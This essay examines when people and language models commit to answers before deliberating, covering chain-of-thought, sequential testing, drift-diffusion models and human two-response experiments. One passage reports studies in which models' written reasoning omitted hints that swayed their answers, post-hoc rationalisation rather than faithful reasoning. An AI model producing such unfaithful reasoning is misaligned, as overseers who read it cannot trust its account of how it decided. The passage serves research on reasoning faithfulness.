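# When a model should be allowed to commit to an answer before deliberating

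## What it means to commit before deliberating

To commit before deliberating is to settle on an answer before working through the reasons for it. People often do this, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can answer a question outright or write out pages of reasoning first. How much an early answer matters depends heavily on the question. For the same model, it can matter more when the question is "What is 17 × 24?" than when it is "What is the capital of France?"

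The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used two examples to describe how people think in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. People can't help thinking of Paris when someone mentions the capital of France, but they have to work out 17 × 24. Most can tell at a glance that 123 is too small and 12,609 too large. They can't rule out 568 until they add 17 × 20, which is 340, to 17 × 4, which is 68, and get 408.

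Language models show much the same divide. Their training text pairs France with Paris so often that further reasoning could only repeat the answer. A product, however, usually has to be computed from parts. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed a model that had learned multi-digit multiplication and found that it stored the products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later. A model that answers at once has to do all of that in the computation that produces the first few characters. If that computation falls short, the model still produces a number, which might be 398, with about the right size, the right last digit and no sign that it is a guess.

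Strong recent models can calculate 17 × 24 without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, ten solved examples and kept it from writing any reasoning. It got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. Answering 17 × 24 instantly is therefore risky mainly for weaker models, while the strongest models lose accuracy only on harder arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems where the first 15 significant digits had to match. Its multiplication score fell from 97.8% at the maximum reasoning setting to 14.2% at the minimum, while its addition score fell only from 98.4% to 76.6%. Whether a question is safe to answer instantly therefore depends on both the question and the model.

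### Leaning, commitment and stated answer

"The model has committed to an answer" can mean several things, and arguments about early commitment go wrong when people confuse them. A **leaning** is the answer a person or model would give if stopped now, though it may still change. A **commitment** is the state in which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. A **stated answer** is the one written or spoken.

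A model's leaning is the answer it would give if interrupted, and a commitment is a leaning that has stopped changing. Suppose a model working on 17 × 24 has just written that 17 × 20 is 340. If interrupted there, it might answer 398, but this is only a leaning, because the next line of working changes the answer to 408. Once the model has written both partial products, it would answer 408 if interrupted at any later point, so it has committed even though it has not yet stated an answer. A model can also state an answer without committing to it, as when it writes 398 immediately, adds the working as a check, and corrects itself.

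The finished text often leaves it unclear whether a model worked out its answer or had settled on it beforehand. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B, a small model, multiplying 62 by 79. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. It may have slipped in the last addition, or it may have been leaning towards 4,858 all along, so that the working made no difference. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes failures of the second kind, in which the model has already settled on an answer and gives it regardless of its written reasoning, which is often sound.

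Researchers usually identify a commitment by finding the point after which the model's answer never changed. But an answer can stay the same either because nothing would have changed it or because every later step happened to support it. Only the first is a commitment in the strict sense, and telling the two apart requires an experiment that gives the model contrary reasoning.

### How a model arrives at an answer

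A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token therefore affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, and "08" a probability of 0.5 after "4", it gives 408 a probability of 0.3. This is also why an answer stated early can persist. Once the model has written 398, it computes every later token from text that contains 398.

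The model turns text into probabilities by running it through a stack of layers. Each layer performs arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations, and hands the result to the next. Baherwani and colleagues point out that one run through the stack, called a forward pass, involves billions of computations to produce a single token. The number of layers is ordinarily fixed, which limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it writes a token. Looped layers, which the model runs repeatedly, loosen that limit, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses them. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that looping adds hidden computation before the next token, much as extra layers would, so such a model may need to write less.

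A model's activations contain far more information than its written output, and researchers try to read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out one piece of information, such as the coming answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on a seven-billion-parameter model doing addition, and they recovered the carries (the 1 that moves to the next column). Dalton then swapped activations between problems with opposite carries, which should have changed one digit of the answer. One method of swapping gave the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never did. Finding an answer in the activations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model has committed to that answer, or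 even leans toward it.

Models usually get around the limit on a single forward pass by writing out their reasoning before the final answer, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). The text works like scratch paper. Once 340 and 68 are written down, the model only has to add them. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within one pass.

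Researchers can also use forced answering, in which they interrupt a chain of thought and make the model answer at once, to see which answer it is leaning towards. Just asking for an immediate answer is unreliable. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 downloadable models to give only the final answer and never show working, but the models still wrote at length about a third of the time. How researchers obtain the immediate answer can change their conclusions. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought improved the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer immediately, but by 16.0 points over answers that the team began for it and cut off after a few words.

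Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid interruption altogether and compute the leaning from the model's own probabilities. For a yes-or-no question they take

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability of the model continuing with that answer from the current point. At δ = 0 the two are level. At δ = 2 the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which puts "yes" at 88%. They date the commitment to the earliest token at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and after which it never loses the lead. Their test questions were simple, for example whether four numbers add up to an even total, and the model had to write several lines before its verdict. On average the commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable. It was no guarantee of truth: in one set of 64 questions the model got ten wrong, and it had committed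 to eight of those wrong answers before writing them.

### What training rewards

Chains of thought began as a prompting trick in 2022, when researchers found that models did better if asked to think step by step, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to do this unprompted. The resulting reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought before answering. They are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

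The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 responses. A program checks each final answer against the known one, and also checks that the reasoning and the answer sit between the right markers. Nothing checks the steps. Each response then gets a score relative to its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

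Ignoring the formatting reward, if four of the 16 responses are right and earn 1 each while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole response, so a chain of thought that computes 408 gets the same score as one that guesses 408 in its first line and pads out the rest.

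DeepSeek deliberately did not reward the reasoning steps, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. Over training, accuracy on the AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew longer, and the model began to recheck its work without being taught to, with a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait". Rewarding outcomes can therefore produce reconsideration, but an outcome reward cannot distinguish reconsideration that changed the answer from text that only looks like reconsideration.

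### Defect or economy

On one view, early commitment is a defect because reasoning that starts after the answer is settled cannot correct it. The reasoning becomes post-hoc justification, text that supports an answer, right or wrong, without having produced it. The AI company Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint swayed the answer. The hint appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25% of these cases, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. More training on correct final answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to reason faithfully in writing.

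The opposing view is that committing early saves time and money, since many questions, such as the capital of France, need no deliberation. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, gives the example of a history question on which its probe predicted the right answer with high confidence before the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went over the options several times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the reasoning looked genuine. If the text written after the commitment is surplus, it can be cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) shortened chains of thought by up to 55% this way with negligible loss of performance. Kahneman similarly says that it would be "impossibly tedious" for people to constantly question their own thinking.

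More evidence that models settle early will not show which of these views is right, because both predict it. The hint experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear from their numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, so they were more like naming the capital of France than doing a long multiplication. The problem also looks smaller without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found post-hoc rationalisation in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

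Evidence would favour the economy view if early commitments clustered on questions the model gets right anyway, and if cutting the remaining text did not reduce accuracy. The second finding would be ambiguous, because accuracy would also stay the same if the model's reasoning never corrected anything, which is the problem described by the defect view. Evidence would favour the defect view if a version of the model that kept its answer open for longer correctly answered many of the same questions that the original got wrong, since this would show that early commitment was reducing accuracy.

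### Confidence and calibration

Any rule for letting a model answer early needs some sign that the answer is good. The obvious one is confidence, the probability that a person or model assigns to an answer being right. One can compute a model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask the model to state it, and the two figures may differ. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a model gives 200 answers, each with 90% confidence, it is well calibrated if 180 are right. If only 140 are right, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A developer who let this model skip reasoning whenever its confidence reached 90% would then get 60 errors in those 200 answers instead of the expected 20.

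Good calibration overall is still not enough. The 180 right answers could be 99 of 100 capitals and 81 of 100 products. The model's 90% confidence would then match its overall accuracy, but it would get 19% of the products wrong, nearly twice the 10% its confidence implies.

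## How to work out when more thinking is worth its cost

Whether to answer now depends on how much more thought would help, as well as on current confidence. Someone who is 80% sure should keep thinking if another minute would probably bring them to 95%, but not if it would bring them only to 81%. A stopping rule, which determines when to stop gathering evidence or reasoning and answer, therefore has to compare the benefit of more thought with the time and effort it would take. Statisticians solved the simplest version of this problem in the 1940s, and psychologists later found that much the same mathematics describes how people make quick choices.

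Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, that start out equally likely. Clues arrive one at a time, and each points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. One way to decide is to keep count and answer as soon as one option leads by k clues.

### Stopping at a lead

The statistician Abraham Wald devised this kind of rule during the Second World War. A US Navy captain had objected that ammunition trials of a fixed size wasted rounds, since an experienced officer could often see the result long before the end. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) weighs two hypotheses against each other after every observation. Each observation x contributes

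log [P(x if A is true) / P(x if B is true)],

and the tester adds up the contributions until the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. In the example, a clue for A contributes log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a clue for B contributes −0.85. Opposing clues cancel, so only the lead matters, and a lead of k puts the odds at (7/3)ᵏ to 1. A lead of three gives odds of 12.7 to 1, or a confidence of 0.927, whether the count stands at three to none or at 13 to 10.

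The average number of clues depends on P, the probability of ending on the right answer. The right answer finishes ahead by an average of k(2P − 1) clues. Each clue adds an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to that lead, so the average number of clues is k(2P − 1)/0.4, which is 6.4 for k = 3.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The saving can be large. Following the majority of a fixed number of clues gives an accuracy of 0.922 with 11 clues and 0.938 with 13. Stopping as soon as one answer leads by three clues gives 0.927 with about half as many on average. Much of the saving comes from the 37% of questions on which the first three clues agree, because the rule stops after those three.

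### Putting a price on a clue

The theorem compares tests that are equally accurate, so it doesn't determine how accurate a test should be. That depends on the penalty for using each clue. MIT lecture notes on sequential testing define the total to minimise as Nc plus the loss from any error, where N is the number of observations (here, clues) and c is the penalty for each. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the net value of each rule is its accuracy minus the total penalty for its clues.

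| Lead needed (k) | Accuracy | Average clues | Net value at 0.02 a clue | Net value at 0.05 a clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.776 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 0.799 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.780 | 0.500 |

Waiting for a larger lead is worthwhile as long as the accuracy gained per extra clue is greater than the penalty per clue. This gain shrinks as the lead grows. Going from a lead of one to a lead of two takes 2.4 more clues on average and adds 0.145 of accuracy, or 0.059 per clue. Going from two to three adds 0.028 per clue, and going from three to four adds 0.014. The best lead is therefore three when the penalty is 0.02 per clue, and two when it is 0.05.

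The same arithmetic applies to people who already have an opinion. Someone who starts out 0.927 sure of A, perhaps because they have seen the question before, is in the same position as someone who started with no opinion and has reached a lead of three. If each clue carries a penalty of 0.02, getting to 0.967 would raise accuracy by 0.040 but add a penalty of 0.059, so they should answer at once. If the penalty is 0.01 per clue, they should think first.

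The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald stated the general principle in 1991, for programs that have to choose which computations to run. The value of a computation is

E[value of the best choice after it] − value of the best choice now − cost of the computation,

where E stands for the expected value. One should think on only while this is positive. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of their chapter on the subject, lists two cases in which computing is pointless: when the time it takes costs more than it gains, and when it cannot make a difference. Learning that one was right all along has no value under this definition, however reassuring it may be.

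The principle should be applied by comparing stopping now with the best plan for continuing, which may run to many steps. It is easy to look only one step ahead instead. For example, someone with a lead of one is 0.70 sure. The next clue will either extend the lead to two or bring it back to a tie, and neither gives a reason to switch answers. The clue has no value by itself, so someone who considers only that clue will stop. But continuing to a lead of three takes 5.4 more clues on average, for a total cost of 0.108 at 0.02 each, and raises accuracy by 0.227.

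### Human choice as a drift towards a threshold

Psychologists use a continuous version of clue counting to model quick decisions. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, wanted to explain how people judge whether a word was on a list they had studied. He described a counter that starts at Z, rises by one for each feature of the word that matches the memory and falls by one for each that does not. It gives "match" if it reaches A and "no match" if it reaches zero. He then shrank the steps until the count became a smooth but jittery path, which gives the drift-diffusion model:

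dx = v dt + s dW.

Here x is the accumulated evidence, dW is a random nudge in each instant dt, and s is the amount of noise. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for one option, so it is large when the question is easy. The other two quantities in the decision process are the starting point and the distance between the two thresholds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science equates the starting point with a person's prior belief, so a starting point close to one threshold means a strong leaning before any evidence has come in.

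The thresholds determine the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. With drift and noise both equal to 1 and a neutral start, thresholds at +1 and −1 give 88% accuracy in an average of 0.76 units of time. Moving them to +2 and −2 gives 98% accuracy but takes 1.93 units, about two and a half times as long. When the thresholds are close, an unlucky run of noise can reach the wrong one before the drift can pull the path back. Ratcliff used this to explain why people who are told to hurry, and so accept less evidence, make more mistakes.

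Interpreting a slow or hasty answer requires separating the threshold from the drift. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reports that in many tasks older adults take in evidence about as good as younger adults do, so their drift is about as high. They respond more slowly because they require more evidence before answering and spend longer on the parts of the task outside the decision, such as making the response.

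Ratcliff and colleagues limit the diffusion decision model to decisions that people make in a second or two, such as which side to pass a parked car on, as opposed to prolonged deliberation, such as choosing a car to buy. The model's success with flickering dots and word lists is therefore weak evidence about how people or machines work through a page of reasoning. The math for deciding when to stop applies to longer thought wherever its assumptions hold, but the model's account of the psychology may not.

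### When the threshold should fall

In the clue example, the required lead never changes because every clue is known to be 70% reliable. Usually, people do not know how hard a question is until they have tried it. Suppose that clues are 80% reliable on half of all questions and 60% reliable on the rest, and that nobody can tell which kind they have. A lead of three then gives a confidence of 0.91 after three clues but only 0.81 after 13, because a lead that small after 13 clues makes it 80% likely that the question is one of the hard ones.

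Further effort also helps less on a hard question. With a penalty of 0.02 per clue, someone who knew the question was easy should wait for a lead of three, which would make them 0.985 sure, but if they knew it was hard, they should stop at a lead of two, when they would be only 0.69 sure. So as a question takes longer and starts to look hard, it makes sense to accept lower confidence and move on.

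Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out the general case. If g is the current probability that A is right, the value of being in that position at time t is

V(g, t) = max { g, 1 − g, E[V(g′, t + δt)] − c(t)δt }.

The three terms are the value of answering A, the value of answering B, and the value of waiting a moment δt, which costs c(t) per unit of time and gives a new probability g′. One should answer as soon as either of the first two is the largest. When difficulty is known and the cost is constant, the solution is Wald's test, with a fixed threshold. When difficulty varies, the threshold falls towards 0.5 over time even if the cost stays constant, and it falls faster if the cost rises or the questions are harder on the whole. Drugowitsch and colleagues showed that a drift-diffusion process gives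 the best possible decisions if its thresholds move inwards on the right schedule, so a brain could follow that schedule without solving the equation while deciding.

The team then worked backwards from the choices of two monkeys and six people, who had judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, to find the cost of time that would make those choices optimal. This cost was flat at first and then rose. The method assumes that the choices were optimal, so any mistake the monkeys or people made in deciding when to stop would show up as a cost. The people's pay also did not depend on how well they did, so it is unclear what they were trying to maximise.

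A better test is to change the cost and see how people respond. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, gave four people a similar task, with a point for each right answer and a point off for each wrong one. Partway through, the experimenters put hidden deadlines on half the trials without telling the participants. At their old pace, the participants would have lost about 10% of trials to the deadlines, but they sped up and lost fewer than 5%. Response times fell by 34% on trials where the dots had no overall direction, so that thinking could not help, compared with 9% on the easiest trials. The estimated thresholds already fell with time before the deadlines were introduced, and fell more steeply afterwards. They came close to the best possible schedule, though their shape differed from person to person. Accuracy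 dropped only slightly.

Not everyone accepts that people normally lower their thresholds. The usual evidence is that slow answers are wrong more often than fast ones, but a fixed threshold predicts the same pattern if difficulty varies from trial to trial, since hard trials are both slower and more error-prone. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) compared the two accounts on human and monkey data from three kinds of task and favoured fixed thresholds overall, though the result depended somewhat on the task and on how much practice the subjects had. Ratcliff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 review, but Ratcliff and Scott Brown worked on both papers, so the findings are not independent. The review found that support for falling thresholds came mostly from monkeys, or from people doing tasks designed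 for monkeys. Kira's participants fit that description fairly well, since they had practised the dots task until their scores levelled off. People may rarely learn to lower their thresholds unless they repeat one task thousands of times and see their score after every trial.

### Where the cost comes from

Thinking longer about one question leaves less time for other things. Suppose each clue takes a second, right answers earn a point, wrong answers lose one, and the aim is to earn the most points per second. If the next question comes two seconds after each answer, it is best to answer on the first clue. With a ten-second gap, it is best to wait until one answer leads by three clues, because the seconds saved by hurrying are a smaller share of the time each question takes. Drugowitsch and colleagues likewise found that the best threshold for answering falls faster when the gaps between questions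 are short.

Ratcliff and colleagues doubt that people care about points per second. They imagine two students in a two-hour exam, one of whom scores 60% in an hour and leaves, while the other uses both hours and scores 80%. The second student does better on the course, even though the first earned marks faster. If the second hour has no other use, nothing is lost by spending it on the exam. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, make the related point that the best balance between caution and speed depends on a person's goals and the time available.

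Resource rationality extends this idea from single decisions to the whole mind. Lieder (2020) redefines rationality as using the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing power. Someone who pays 0.05 a clue, stops at a lead of two and gets 15% of answers wrong is fully rational in this sense, although anyone with free clues could do better. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that models based on resource rationality can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models by building a training reward from Russell and Wefald's value of computation.

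Resource-rational accounts risk explaining too much, because almost any habit of stopping early is optimal if the cost of thinking is high enough. Explaining an error this way therefore requires an estimate of the cost that doesn't come from the error itself. Kira's experiment partly meets this requirement, because the experimenters raised the cost themselves and the thresholds moved in the predicted direction.

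### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The first step is to check calibration. Suppose someone feels 0.927 sure of an answer but is right only 70% of the time when they feel that sure. If each clue takes 0.02 off their score, they answer at once and average 0.70. Had they known their true accuracy, they would have gathered clues until they had a lead of three and averaged 0.819 after the deductions, so overconfidence lowers their average by 0.119. Underconfidence does about half as much damage. Someone who is right 92.7% of the time but feels only 0.70 sure gathers clues they hardly need, and averages 0.061 less than if they had answered at once.

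A person can read the clues without bias and still be miscalibrated. Drugowitsch and colleagues note that anyone who treats every question as average in difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. With the mixture of 80% and 60% clues, someone who assumes every clue is 70% reliable will be 92.7% confident at a lead of three, but will be right 98.5% of the time on the easy questions and 77% of the time on the hard ones.

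The sums also hold only if each clue brings new information. If every clue arrives twice and the person counts both copies, an apparent lead of three is really a lead of two. They feel 92.7% sure but are right 84.5% of the time, and they have seen 5.9 clues on average, counting copies, which is nearly as many as a genuine lead of three would take. If every clue after the first simply repeats it, they always reach a lead of three after three clues and are right 70% of the time, so they would have done better to answer after the first. Raising the threshold does not help, because at a lead of ten they would feel more than 99.9% sure and still be right 70% of the time. A language model that rechecks its own work faces the same problem if the check tends to repeat the original mistake.

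New evidence can still mislead if the early part of it points to the wrong answer. Ratcliff and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to judge statements such as "a bird is a robin" as soon as a signal sounded. People mostly answered "true" when the signal came early, because birds and robins are so strongly associated, and "false" when it came later, because the evidence had changed direction. On questions like these, a model with a low threshold would commit to the first answer, and its confidence would not show that the answer was wrong.

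Choosing the best lead also requires knowing the stakes. If each clue deducts 0.05 from the score, raising the value of a right answer from 1 to 10 raises the best lead from two to five. A chatbot asked for the maximum dose of a drug may not know whether the user is writing a quiz or treating a patient. If the two were equally likely and a right answer were worth 1 for the quiz and 10 for the patient, the best single policy would be to wait for a lead of four, which is too high for the quiz and too low for the patient. Being able to take an answer back lowers the stakes. If someone will catch half of all wrong answers in time to correct them with no loss, a deduction of 0.02 per clue has the same effect on the best lead as 0.04 would without corrections, and the best lead drops from three to two.

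Finally, the answer has to stay open to change for as long as the thinking continues. When someone waits for a lead of three, their final answer differs from the one the first clue suggested on 27% of questions. The change corrects an error on about 25% of questions and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on about 2%. These changes account for all of the improvement in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.927. Someone who committed after the first clue could go through the same 5.4 further clues and would still be right 70% of the time.

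## How good people's first answers are

Psychologists can measure how often people's first answers are wrong, how often further thought changes them, and whether it improves them, by asking the same question twice. In the two-response method, participants first give whatever answer comes to mind. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues used this method in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), and also asked people how right their first answer felt. In *Instinct vs Reason* (2010), Thompson had proposed that an intuition consists of an answer and a "feeling of rightness" about it, and that this feeling determines how likely a person is to go on to analyse the problem. The 2011 experiments supported this. When a first answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. Overall,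 though, they spent little time rethinking and rarely changed their answers.

The feeling of rightness seems to come from ease, since answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel more right. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long people took to enter an answer they had already thought of. This made no detectable difference to the feeling or to how much people reflected, so both probably depend on how fast the answer comes to mind. Wrong answers can come to mind fast too. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

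### Right from the start

Thompson's participants might have deliberated before giving their "first" answer, since little besides the instructions stopped them. Bago and De Neys (2017) made this much harder in *Fast logic*, using four online experiments with 419 people in total. In one, they only told people to answer quickly. In another, they allowed three seconds, a limit they set by timing a separate group who just read the problems and clicked on an answer. In a third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, which used up the working memory that deliberation needs. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots.

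In the important problems, the tempting answer differs from the correct one. For example, a study includes 995 accountants and five clowns, and a participant called Person L is funny. Is L more likely to be a clown or an accountant? "Clown" is tempting, but the two would be equally likely only if being funny were 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants. Other problems asked whether a conclusion followed logically, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

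| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When people ended with the right answer, they had given it the first time in 74.8% of cases on the group-size problems and 87.6% on the logic problems. Bago and De Neys emphasise this result, but the extra time also helped very little. Accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on the group-size problems and from 46% to 48% on the logic problems. People corrected only 15% of their wrong first answers on the group-size problems and 11% on the logic problems.

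Some of the right first answers must have been lucky guesses, because each problem had only two options. The control problems, on which the tempting answer is also correct, allow a rough estimate of how many. If every wrong first answer to a control problem was a guess, and people guessed equally often on the other problems, lucky guesses would account for about eight of the 33 percentage points of first-answer accuracy on the group-size problems, but 23 of the 46 on the logic problems. The evidence for good intuitions is therefore much stronger for the group-size problems. The average participant also showed the same pattern of answers on 85% of the group-size problems, so some people seem to have reliably good first answers to them and others reliably bad ones.

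Confidence predicted whether people would keep their first answer much better than it predicted whether that answer was correct. It was very high both when people gave the right answer twice and when they gave the wrong answer twice. When they changed their answer in either direction, they were less confident and took longer. Someone who stopped thinking whenever they felt sure would therefore keep most of their mistakes.

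People's confidence still shows some sign of their errors. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments in which people who gave the tempting wrong answer were generally slower and less confident than they were on control problems, though some studies did not find this. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) found lower confidence with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which most people answer with "two" even though the ark was Noah's. People who missed the error were less confident than usual, even when they had little chance to deliberate, and others noticed it without needing to deliberate.

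### What deliberation is for

These results count against an older account, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend and Kahneman made famous. It holds that a fast process supplies a default answer, which stands unless a slower, more effortful process corrects it. On this account, people say ten cents because they don't check. The evidence for it was that people who answered such problems correctly tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and that time pressure often led to more errors.

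De Neys replies that time pressure has a real but small effect. In one of the largest experiments he reviews, limiting deliberation on a wide range of these problems reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%, so most of the right answers did not depend on deliberation.

He also sees a logical problem with the older account. People need some way of knowing when to deliberate. If the signal is a clash between the fast answer and the answer they would reach by deliberating, they have to deliberate first to find out whether they should. De Neys's solution is that both answers can be intuitive. Adults have practised fractions at school, so when they choose between a tray with one red marble in ten and a tray with nine in 100, they may feel drawn to the nine red marbles and to the better odds at the same time. He suggests that uncertainty might then be

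U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, from 0 to 1. People deliberate when U exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, someone with intuitions of strength 0.9 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.4 and answers at once. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.8 and they stop to think. Thinking changes the strengths, and they stop when U falls below the threshold again.

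This resembles waiting for one option to lead by enough clues, except that the lead reflects how well practised each intuition is, and practice can favour the wrong answer. Someone with a single strong intuition of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1 and will not deliberate, whether or not they are right. Deliberation can also make people surer of a wrong answer. De Neys says that people sometimes use it to look for an argument for the answer they already prefer. If they find one, their uncertainty drops and they stop. The model can therefore explain the confident, uncorrected errors in the two-response experiments. But De Neys presents it as a sketch, and it is easy to fit to past results unless someone measures the strengths of the intuitions independently.

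The journal printed his article with replies from other researchers. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, welcomed the break with the older account but saw little reason to distinguish two kinds of thinking. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, argued by contrast that research on how people work out what others are thinking offers abundant evidence that some answers are available only to one process. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objected to the experiments themselves, arguing that researchers learn little about what a process could do alone by watching another interfere with it.

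De Neys accepts that no deadline can prove that people did not deliberate at all. But this matters less for deciding when to stop than it does for the theory. If an answer given in three seconds is nearly as accurate as one given after unlimited thought, the extra time added little accuracy, whether or not people deliberated before giving the first answer.

Deliberation may also help people explain their answers. In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency* (2024), people justified their answers to three kinds of problem. In two of the three, people who answered correctly after deliberating were more likely to give a sound reason than people who answered correctly under time pressure. Someone who has to explain an answer may therefore need to deliberate even if their first answer was right.

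### Changed exam answers

Exams offer a similar comparison with more at stake, because students can change their answers, though many have heard that they shouldn't. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005) tries to explain why people believe this when nearly all the research contradicts it. In a later account of the work, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues say they checked the psychology exams of 1,561 students at the University of Illinois for signs of changed answers. They found 3,291 changes, of which 51% were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The students gained about 850 marks in total, or roughly half a mark each.

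About three in four students nevertheless expect changing answers to lower their scores. Kruger and colleagues argue that people remember switching away from a right answer better than failing to switch to one, because they regret it more. In one experiment, people watched a mock game show in which a contestant either always stuck with their first answer or always switched. By design, both strategies got the same number of questions right, but viewers rated sticking as better. They found the switcher's mistakes more frustrating, and the more frustrated they were, the more they remembered switching as harmful.

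Some people who train doctors still believe that students should stick with their first answers. Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, surveyed 87 directors of American pathology training programmes. Eighty had heard this advice. Of all 87, 22 believed it, 23 disbelieved it and 42 were unsure. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 75 studies, in which 57% of answer changes were from wrong to right and 21% were from right to wrong.

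Students choose which answers to change, and they generally choose those they already doubt, so the exam results don't show that students should change more answers. If a student with 80% of their answers right changed answers at random, 80% of the changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one, and at most 20% could correct a wrong one. The results show that students are fairly good at spotting their own mistakes, but provide little evidence about the answers they left alone.

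*Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* reports that medical licensing candidates kept 88% to 92% of the answers they went back to. Reviewing answers helped the strongest candidates most. Their changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by 1.58 to 1, compared with 1.28 to 1 among the weakest candidates. The average gain was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

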